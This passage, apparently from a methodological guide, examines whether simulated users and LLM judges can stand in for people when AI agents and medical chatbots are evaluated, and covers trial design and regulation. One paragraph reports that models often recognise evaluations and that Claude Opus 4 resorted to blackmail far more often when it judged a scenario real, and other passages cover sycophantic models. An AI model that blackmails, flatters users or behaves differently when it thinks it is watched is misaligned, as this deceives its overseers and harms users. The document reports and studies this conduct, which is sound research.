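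A developer can avoid most of this problem by sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring simulated success with another.

### Differences between populations

Sorting does not affect comparisons of how often the agent succeeded with different groups of people:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
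| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two US groups remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although that comparison includes only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were small enough that they could be due to chance.

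The study doesn't establish why the agent did worse with one group. The participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so differences other than dialect could have contributed. One clue is that the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, for the second group (39% of conversations against 25%). The standard simulated customer writes in only one way, so its single success rate for each task couldn't show a developer that the agent would serve some customers worse than others.

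Telling the simulator whom to play didn't reliably help. Seshadri and colleagues gave it a typical name and a home city from each country, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration gap shrank by 7.9 points for Indian participants, grew by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. The researchers sorted the tasks again for each version, so some of these changes are probably noise too.

### Comparing 31 simulators with 451 people

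*Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, which first appeared in March 2026, covers all 165 tasks in τ-bench. Its researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and collected three human conversations for each task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and scored each one on a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the plain average of six parts:

| Part | What it compares with people | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
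|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, hedging, pushing back | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcomes | 100 minus the calibration gap | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Closeness to people's survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 |
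| **Index** | | **92.7** | **76.0** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator. For each behaviour, the score is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two rates. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or 48 out of 100, for politeness. People score below 100 because their scores come from comparing separate groups of participants with each other.

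The researchers found differences in all four kinds of behaviour:

- **Style.** People sent messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 1% of the time.
- **Information.** Simulators tended to pack in names, order numbers and other details before the agent asked. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave nearly twice as many such details per message as people did.
- **Clarification.** GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8B hardly hedged at all.
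- **Reaction to errors.** People complained or bluntly repeated themselves, while GPT-4o more often apologised and suggested something else. The researchers counted these reactions in all messages, including ones that didn't follow an error, so this measure is the loosest of the four.

Together these habits make the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The rate was lower with the four simulators trained to imitate users, but the researchers attributed this to those simulators' failure to follow complicated instructions.

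Simulators also generally gave higher ratings than people in the survey about the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness more than half the scale higher than people did, and its overall performance 18% of the scale higher. But it gave slightly lower ratings than people on whether the agent had completed the task.

The database check also matched people's opinions poorly. People considered 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either the check or the person can be wrong, since later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks, and a customer can't see whether the refund went to the right card. In both studies, the "success rate with people" is the share of conversations with people that passed a program's check, and the customers might have judged those conversations differently.

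### Stronger models are not reliably better customers

Newer models tended to score higher on the index within OpenAI's GPT series, but often didn't in other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Developers train assistants to be helpful, clear and patient, but customers often have none of these qualities.

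Better prompting didn't solve the problem in a small test with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The researchers asked the model to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, vary its tone and get frustrated. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but it hedged twice as often as people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The calibration gap grew from 18 points to 29.

For a developer who only wants a success rate, the calibration gap is a better guide than the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 on the index because its messages don't look much like a person's, but its calibration gap was 8.1 points, the same as the gap between different groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 but had a gap of 17.2 points. The behavioural scores are more useful for studying how an agent copes with rude or vague customers.

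### Where the two comparisons agree and differ

Both studies found that simulated customers were two to three times as polite as people, that the agent's success rate varied by several points depending on the simulator, and that simulation overstated average success. With GPT-4o as the simulated customer, Seshadri and colleagues found a calibration gap of 15.1 points for US participants, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* found one of 9.6.

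The way tasks were sorted by difficulty probably explains much of that difference. The larger study set each task's difficulty by its average success over all 31 simulators, which is far more stable than five runs of one simulator. It also compared one group of people with another and found a gap of 8.1, so GPT-4o did only 1.5 points worse than another group of people would have. Seshadri and colleagues have no such baseline. The two studies also used different agents and tasks, so their figures were unlikely to match exactly.

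Only the smaller study compares dialects and countries. The larger one has its own weakness in the human data, because its researchers kept only the human conversations that GPT-5 judged acceptable. One researcher labelled 51 conversations by hand and found 40 acceptable, but GPT-5 had rejected six of those 40. If GPT-5 tended to reject customers who behaved oddly, the remaining conversations make people look more orderly than they are, and the true difference between people and simulators is larger than reported.

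### What checks on the simulator catch

A simulated user can fail by ignoring its instructions or by following them in a way no person would. Checking for the first failure doesn't require human conversations.

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the simulated user, which was played by one of seven models. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model simulated the user. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the user's private instructions into four to eight criteria, such as not giving a phone number before the agent asks for it, and marked every conversation against them. A simulated user passed only if it met all the criteria.

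In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one instruction. A developer who inspects only failures would miss all of these. When the user abandoned its goal or stopped too early, the agent's success rate fell by about 52 points. Revealing information too soon was far more common but lowered success by only four points on average, and often made no difference. However, it led the agent to make about one fewer tool call in the conversations it completed, so an agent trained with such users would get full reward for gathering less information.

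More expensive models were not reliably better. Gemma 31B, an open model, met all the criteria in 84.5% of conversations and cost less than two cents per conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost ten times as much and met them all in 77.8%.

Jain and Sandhu say that their score measures obedience, not realism. They instruct the simulated user to wait for questions, whereas many real customers volunteer everything at once. The marking also misses some failures. In the telecom tasks, where the customer has to change settings on a phone, a program could check what the simulated user had done. It found 54 conversations in which the user skipped a required action, and Claude had passed 23 of them on every criterion. In another case, the simulated user said it was turning off Airplane Mode but never did.

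Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the checks used to evaluate simulated users. They had a simulator replay real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and design files. They then repeated the replays with one of ten deliberate faults, such as a changed goal, a missing requirement or approval of broken work. A sound check should score the faulty replays lower.

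Three existing sets of checks caught six, five and six of the ten faults. The checks' combined scores rose when the simulated user approved broken work, presumably because an agreeable customer makes for a smooth conversation. People who read two replays and were asked which was faulty were right 56% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

All three sets missed favouritism, in which the researchers told the simulated user to excuse one agent's mistakes and praise its work. Some real customers are forgiving, so no single conversation looks wrong, and the fault appears only when one compares agents. Zhou and colleagues detected it by ranking the agents by the simulated users' reactions and comparing that ranking with one from real users. The method could barely distinguish a biased set from a clean one when a tenth of the targeted agent's replays were biased, and it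 became dependable only when well over half were.

Their set of checks caught all ten faults, but they designed both the faults and the checks, and they counted a fault as caught if any one of several scores fell. The checks can still miss faults. Their simulator talked for longer than real users do, so cutting its conversations short made them look more human on several measures.

The overall scores were again a poor guide to how well a simulator works for a particular use. Of the six simulators the researchers compared, the one with the highest overall score ranked 26 of 36 pairs of agents as real users did. The simulator with the second-highest score, from an earlier project called SimulatorArena, matched real users on 30 pairs.

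τ-bench offers some protection against favouritism, because the database check ignores what the customer thinks of the service. A simulated customer could still help one agent along, for instance by correcting its mistakes. Where the simulated user also rates the agent, that protection disappears. In one of Zhou and colleagues' unaltered replays, a user had asked for a logo and banner. One agent delivered image files and another delivered only prompts for making them elsewhere, and the simulated user called both results "perfect".

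### Whether agents recognise a simulated customer

An agent might also notice that its customer is a model and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Believing that it is being tested may affect how a model behaves. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. That is a correlation with what the model wrote, and the scenario was very different from customer service. The 2026 comparisons with people show that a simulated customer leaves plenty of clues, since GPT-5-mini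 put a dash in 59% of its messages and people did so in under 2%. But neither comparison tested whether the agent noticed, so it is unclear how much of the gap between simulated and human results comes from agents recognising that the customer is a model.

### A procedure for testing with simulated users

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. **Use several user models.** Run every agent with the same three or more simulated users, from different developers, and repeat each task several times. Report the range of success rates. If one agent leads only when a model from its own family plays the customer, suspect favouritism.
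2. **Check that each simulated user follows its instructions.** Use a program wherever the user's actions leave a record, and a judge for the rest. Include conversations in which the agent succeeded. Drop any model that often abandons its goal or invents facts.
3. **Sort the tasks by difficulty**, using the average over all the simulated users, and keep these runs separate from the ones that will be compared with people.
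4. **Have people attempt a random sample of tasks from every difficulty level**, and recruit enough of them from each group in the target population to report that group separately. They need to hold their own conversations with the agents, since rating simulated ones would miss the problem. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, four tasks took a person 35 to 40 minutes.
5. **Compare the results level by level and group by group**, keeping the plus and minus signs. Check whether people and simulators put the agents in the same order.

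If the orders match and the gaps are small, the developer can reasonably use the simulators to cover the remaining tasks and to test small changes between human studies. This applies only to the kind of task and the population in the human sample. In both comparisons, people played shop or airline customers with someone else's problem, and the correct outcome was known in advance. An Oxford trial of medical advice, described in the next section, found that simulated patients poorly predicted how real people fared.

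## Deciding when people must take part before release

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave the same medical task to language models alone, people using those models, people without them, and simulated patients. The results from simulated patients would have led a developer to conclude that the chatbots were more helpful than an internet search, but the chatbots were no more helpful to real people, and were worse on one measure.

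### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and one about a new mother who is constantly out of breath. They revised each scenario until they agreed on where the right response fell on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

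The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two scenarios, asking them to imagine that the symptoms were their own. The participants chose one of the five responses and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web), or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

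| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | just under half | about the same as people using the models |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which is the basis for "just under half". It was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had flagged.

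The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% somewhat exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct, and people named only 1.33 on average. The choice of response is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick exactly one. The drop on that measure is about 12 points.

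On their own, the models also chose the right response only 56.3% of the time. This measure is strict, since it counts a neighbouring level as wrong, but a cautious developer would still have hesitated before any member of the public took part. Only the human trial could show that people with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

### Where the information went missing

The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario. In conversations with people, they mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. About a third of people then named one in their final answer. So the rate fell by roughly 26 percentage points before the model made a useful suggestion, and by another 34 or so afterwards.

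The first loss came partly from what people typed. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that chatbots give advice without first interviewing the patient as a doctor would. It cites an old study of 80 outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases.

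It isn't always clear whether the person or the model caused a failure. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues call the two messages very similar and treat the case as an inconsistency in the model. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that only one participant mentioned the headache's sudden onset, an important warning sign, and that doctors learn to ask about such things. The distinction hardly matters for a release decision, because the patient stays at home whichever caused the failure.

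The second loss is harder for a simulator to reproduce. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that people put in their final answers, 39% were relevant, so people chose from the suggestions barely better than chance. An LLM judge reading these conversations could correctly report that the model had mentioned the right condition in most of them, but it would miss that many people left that condition out of their final answers.

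### How well simulated patients predicted real ones

GPT-4o played all the simulated patients. The researchers gave it the scenario and instructed it to behave like a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. It consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers repeated this ten times for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

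The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time (± 5.5 points) and chose the right response 57.3% of the time (± 5.6). The first figure is more than 25 points too high, and the second is about 14 points too high. The first error reverses the conclusion, putting chatbot users more than ten points above the control group when they were actually more than ten points below it.

The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten runs of the same simulated patient chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

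A simulator that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues tested this with a regression for each model, and these are the slopes:

| Model consulted | Right response | Relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

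A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored about 3.3 points higher. The simulated scores swing between 0% and 100%, which lowers the slope even if the two sets of scores are strongly correlated. The slope alone therefore doesn't show that the simulated scores for the right response are "only weakly predictive", as Bean and colleagues call them.

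If the ± figures are 95% intervals, they imply a correlation of r = t / √(t² + 8), where t is the slope divided by its standard error and 8 is the number of scenarios minus two. For the right response, r is about 0.7 with GPT-4o, 0.6 with Llama 3 and 0.4 with Command R+. The simulated patients may therefore have been a fair guide to which scenarios people would misjudge. With only ten scenarios, though, the true correlation for GPT-4o could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. For naming conditions, r is roughly 0, −0.4 and 0, so the simulated patients were no guide to which scenarios people would find hard.

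The experiment used one simulator with one prompt, and Bean and colleagues added it after registering their plan for the human trial. A better simulated patient might behave more like real patients, but a developer would only know that by comparing it with people.

### Newer models and real symptoms

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. Citing internal data, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's current models are significantly better at health questions and that it has phased out the model used in the trial, according to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. Independent tests show that newer models still make dangerous mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to questions about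 breathing problems, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

The reply and that test are both about how well models answer, so neither settles the matter. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own.

Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted in the same CNA Lifestyle article, cautions that people may talk differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. This could bias the result in either direction. Someone who has a stiff neck knows more about it than someone who has only read a description of one, but may also be frightened and in pain.

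The largest study of people with their own symptoms supports part of the case for chatbots. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version. In a subset of 517 conversations, the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses was also right more often than the lists of doctors who read the same transcript, though the doctors couldn't ask questions of their own.

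So a chatbot that asks questions can recover much of what people leave out. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that people welcome such questions even when they delay the answer. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnosis, not what the user concluded or did next, so their result doesn't measure the larger of the two losses in the Oxford trial. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) found that people who prepared for a doctor's appointment with a structured chatbot more often reported feeling ready for it than those who used a plain one, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions.

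Two registered trials come closer to repeating the Oxford design:

- Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* covers 6,360 people who used either DeepSeek or a search engine. They gave an answer before and after using it, so the researchers can measure how much each person improved. The registry lists the trial as complete but gives no results. One of its rules could favour the chatbot. It excludes people who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek, but only those who finished in under three with the search engine, so it may remove more of the careless participants from one group.
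- Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is testing a version of GPT-4o that asks questions first and then sets out the likely conditions and a recommended response in a fixed format. This addresses both losses. It plans to enrol 220 people and finish in July 2027. With two equal groups and one answer each, it could reliably detect only a gain of about 19 points or more.

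### Three meanings of "must"

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior researcher, compares testing chatbots with real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines. The comparison runs together three different reasons why people might have to take part:

- **Evidence.** The developer can't establish the claim any other way.
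- **Law.** A statute or regulator demands it.
- **Commitment.** The developer has promised to do it.

The need for evidence from people often differs from what the law requires. The Oxford trial and AlpacaEval's warning against using its scores for high-stakes decisions are both arguments about evidence, and neither creates a legal duty. A company can comply with every law that applies to it and still have no good evidence that its product works for the people who will use it.

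### When the evidence requires people

The first thing to settle is what happens if the product fails. If the harm is minor and easy to undo, the developer can release the product, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. If the harm is serious or hard to undo, the evidence has to come first, and people have to take part before release if any of these is true:

1. **The outcome depends on what users do.** Users decide what to type, which suggestion to believe and whether to act on it. In the Oxford trial, those decisions accounted for most of the difference between the models' ability and the result. People have to use the system themselves here.
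2. **The validation left out the target population.** A good overall result can hide a failure with one group, as with the LLM judges that passed overall but failed among Latinx raters.
3. **The model was trained against the same judge.** Over-optimisation may have raised the judge's score without improving the answers. Choosing the best of 30 prompts by that score carries the same risk on a smaller scale, and a different judge may share the first one's blind spots.
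4. **The judge is no stronger than the model.** Such a judge can at most halve the number of human ratings needed. "Stronger" means stronger at this task, so a modest judge with the correct answers in front of it may qualify.
5. **The margin is smaller than the judge's error.** The margin is the distance between the score and whatever it has to beat, such as a threshold or the old model's score. Suppose a company requires 95% of answers to be safe, and the judge reports 96%. If the judge has been off by two points in either direction on similar answers, the company doesn't know whether the model passed.

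For the last four, having people rate a random sample of outputs is often enough, and it costs far less than a trial with users. The raters have to come from the target population if that is what was missing, and they have to be experts if ordinary raters would overlook the harmful mistakes.

If none of the five is true, people don't need to take part again, because they already did so in the earlier validation. This will be uncommon for a company releasing its strongest model, because it rarely has a stronger one to act as judge. Under this test, most high-stakes releases by leading developers therefore need at least some human ratings.

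These conditions can't be added up into a score, because a product that meets only the first can need a human trial more urgently than one that meets the other four.

### Three cases

| | Comparing training methods | Minor update to a writing assistant | Public symptom checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or lasting harm? | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Outcome depends on users? | No | Partly | Yes |
| Target population left out? | Doesn't apply | No, if the users are the same | Often |
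| Trained against the judge? | Often | Possibly | Possibly |
| Judge no stronger? | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Margin too small? | Often | Usually | Depends on the threshold |
| **People needed before release?** | **No** | **Usually not** | **Yes** |

Suppose a university group compares two training methods by training a version of a small model with each and having an LLM judge the two versions. Nobody outside the group will use either version, so no release depends on the result. The group can publish which version the judge preferred. To claim that people prefer it too, the group needs people to compare the versions, because the judge may be the same model that labeled the training data.

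**A minor update to a writing assistant.** Users read drafts before sending them, and the developer can restore the old version within hours. The judge probably can't tell whether the update is an improvement, since small changes produce small margins. The developer can still release the update to a small share of users and compare how often they keep the drafts, as long as it doesn't claim beforehand that users will prefer the new version.

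An update that seems "minor" can still harm users. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Even in a product sold for writing emails, a change in tone can affect users who ask about their marriage or their medication. If the update could change how the assistant responds to someone in distress, the answer in the table's first row changes, and the developer should have people test the update before release.

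A public symptom checker can cause serious harm, and the outcome depends heavily on the user, so members of the public have to test it before release. The test also needs a control group. If 60% of users choose the right response, the checker has helped only if fewer would have done so with a search engine.

Developers of such tools often have people review simulated conversations instead. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* is one example. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a framework for testing emergency triage tools, an LLM plays the patient, and people and an LLM judge score the results on the same six-part scorecard. This is a sensible way to check the LLM judge and find bad advice. But the people only rate the results, and no one has to decide whether to call an ambulance. A developer who reports this kind of "human evaluation"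 has not yet tested whether the tool works for patients.

### What laws, regulators and developers require

Most official texts on AI require adequate testing and leave the developer to decide whether that involves people.

| Text | Does it require human participants? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, only testing suited to the system's purpose | Law, but these duties don't apply yet |
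| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | No, only up-to-date evaluation, including adversarial testing | In application since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | No, studies with people are one option | Voluntary |
| US guidance on human factors in medical devices | Yes, it recommends tests with representative users | Current, but not legally binding |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Not as a general rule | Voluntary |

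Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. The testing can, but need not, include trials in real-world conditions. Other articles set rules for such trials, including informed consent, but these apply only if a provider chooses to run one. A provider could therefore rely on simulated users if it could show that they were adequate for the system's purpose. The Oxford results would make that hard to show for a symptom checker.

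The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties apply from August 2028.

**The EU code of practice.** Developers of general-purpose models can sign this code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The chapter calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and lists suitable methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), simulations and human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a dangerous task better with the model than without it. Signatories choose the methods that suit the risk.

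**US medical-device guidance.** The Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors comes closest to requiring tests with people. It recommends that a manufacturer watch at least 15 people from each distinct group of users as they carry out the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. The guidance uses "simulated use" to mean real people using the device in a mock setting, such as a room furnished like a home, so a language model playing the patient would not count.

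Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If a confusing screen misleads one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will be misled. If it misleads one in a hundred, the chance is only 14%. The guidance is also about errors in using a device, so passing such a test doesn't show that patients do better. And it applies only to medical devices. Whether a product counts as one depends largely on what its maker says it is for, so a general chatbot that answers the same questions may not count.

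**Developers' frameworks.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. These frameworks address catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking, and were not written to catch failures such as a chatbot leaving patients confused. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combines automated tests with "deep dives", which may include red-teaming by human experts or laboratory studies. The word "may" leaves that choice to the company, which can also rewrite the framework.

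Anyone checking whether a developer kept a promise to involve people should look at what the developer said those people would do. Experts who attack a model, raters who compare its answers and patients who rely on its advice provide different kinds of evidence, so involving one group does not fulfil a promise to involve another.

### The case for releasing without a human trial

Delaying a release can also do harm. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. If a company holds back a better model for three months of trials, those people keep using the worse one. The right comparison for an update is therefore with the version people already have, and if the new model makes fewer dangerous mistakes in simulation, it is probably safer.

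Trials can also be slow and inconclusive. The Oxford results appeared 16 months after the last participant finished, when the models were already out of date. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 patients in Kenya, whose clinicians worked with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in both groups. After adjustment, the results were compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. If a trial of nearly 10,000 patients can't establish whether a tool helps, requiring proof of benefit before every release would stop most releases.

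Some tests would endanger the people in them. No ethics committee would let researchers leave someone with a suspected stroke alone with an unproven chatbot, but a simulation can test that situation without putting anyone at risk. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* combined 60 invented people with 30 sets of symptoms and found that the model repeatedly underrated some warning signs of an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases and no patients. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the product in that test sent more than half of the emergencies to a doctor within a day or two instead of to hospital.

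Finally, a staged release can reach far more people than any trial, and those people bring their own problems and describe them in their own words. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker, over 28 weeks. A trial of 1,000 people would probably miss a rare failure that could turn up many times in that many sessions.

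These are good reasons not to demand a trial for every release, but they are weaker for a product like a symptom checker. The delay would be shorter than the Oxford timetable suggests, because most of those 16 months were spent on analysis and publication. Collecting the data took under eight weeks, and at £2.25 each the participants cost about £2,900. Such a trial can reveal that users do worse than they would with a search engine, which a developer could have learned before release, though it can't prove that patients will be healthier.

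Researchers can protect participants and still include them. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios so that nobody could come to harm, and they recommend moving to more realistic tests only once a model succeeds on those. The next step can be a supervised test with real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added information in as many as six. With 98 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%, so the result supports a larger supervised study but not yet an unsupervised release.

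In a staged release, the developer learns only about outcomes that somebody records, and may never learn about a patient who followed bad advice and stayed at home. Symptomate's logs include what users said they intended to do next, but not whether they were ill or what happened to them. Users also chose between the older questionnaire and the newer chatbot, so differences in the results may reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Even Breda and colleagues, who surveyed their participants two weeks later, obtained a doctor's diagnosis for only 1,228 of 13,917, or 9%.

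Random assignment and medical records would solve much of this. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot and compared doctors' prescriptions in 5,838 visits with access and 5,828 without. Such a study is a trial, even if the developer calls it something else, and it needs consent and a rule for stopping. Without such planning, developers may learn very little from a release. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies to include, and all four tested older, rule-based tools.

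## Running the human evaluation and acting on conflicting results

"Human evaluation" covers several kinds of evidence, and the right one depends on what the developer wants to claim.

| Kind of evidence | What it can support | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters compare or grade answers | People like these raters prefer the answers | Whether the answers are true or help anyone |
| Domain experts check answers | The answers meet professional standards | What users will understand or do |
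| Participants play a role, such as a customer with a broken lamp | People can complete the task with the system | How people act when the problem is their own |
| A randomised trial compares people with and without the system | The system changes what people achieve | Rare harms, or effects that appear after the trial |
| A small pilot puts the system in front of real users | The system copes with some real problems | Rare harms, or whether users needed the system at all |

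These can overlap. The Oxford trial, for example, was a randomised trial of people playing patients. It usually makes sense to start with experts, because they may find a dangerous answer in an afternoon, before any member of the public has used the system.

### Why role-play is a partial simulation

Someone playing a role types their own messages and makes their own mistakes, but the researcher has invented the problem. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), for example, gave people customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The original scripts told the simulated customer how to behave, with directions such as "you are a mysterious person and do not want to reveal much". The study removed these directions for the human participants but kept every goal and constraint that success depended on. The participants' wording, hesitation and reactions were therefore real, but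 the goal and the facts came from the script, and nobody stood to lose any money.

Two experiments on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them, suggest that its effect can look larger when people imagine a situation than when they discuss one they have lived through. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 804 people read about an invented conflict and a chatbot's reply to it, then answer as if the conflict were theirs. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. People who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right than people who got franker ones, by 62% for invented conflicts and 25% for real ones. They were also less willing to make amends, by 28% for invented conflicts and 10% for real ones.

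The experiments also differed in length and format, so role-play may explain only part of the gap. Still, the effect in the invented conflicts was in the right direction but much larger, which is a good reason not to use role-play to predict the size of an effect after release.

### Designing the trial

A company testing whether its symptom checker helps people choose the right response should decide in advance whom to recruit from the target population and whom to exclude. To report results separately for a group, such as people over 65, it needs a full sample of that group.

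Participants should do the whole task, up to the decision that matters, with no more guidance than they would have at home. The trial also has to last long enough for the suspected harm to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, one of which lasted three weeks. A 20-minute test would have shown only that the sycophantic chatbot made people feel supported. By the end of the three weeks, its users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions.

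The comparison group should do whatever people would do without the product, such as using a search engine or the old version. A computer should assign people to the groups at random, and whoever scores the results shouldn't know which group each person was in.

The company should also choose one main outcome before it collects any data, and publicly register it with the planned analysis. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, it has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The main outcome should be something users achieve, with their satisfaction as a secondary measure. The plan also has to cover people who drop out. Counting them as failures is strict, but leaving them out can make the product look better than it is if they left because they were struggling.

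### How many people to recruit

For an outcome that people either reach or don't, the usual formula is:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the company expects in the two groups. The 7.85 comes from two conventions. With 80% power, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. At the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. (7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where the two numbers are the matching points on the normal curve.)

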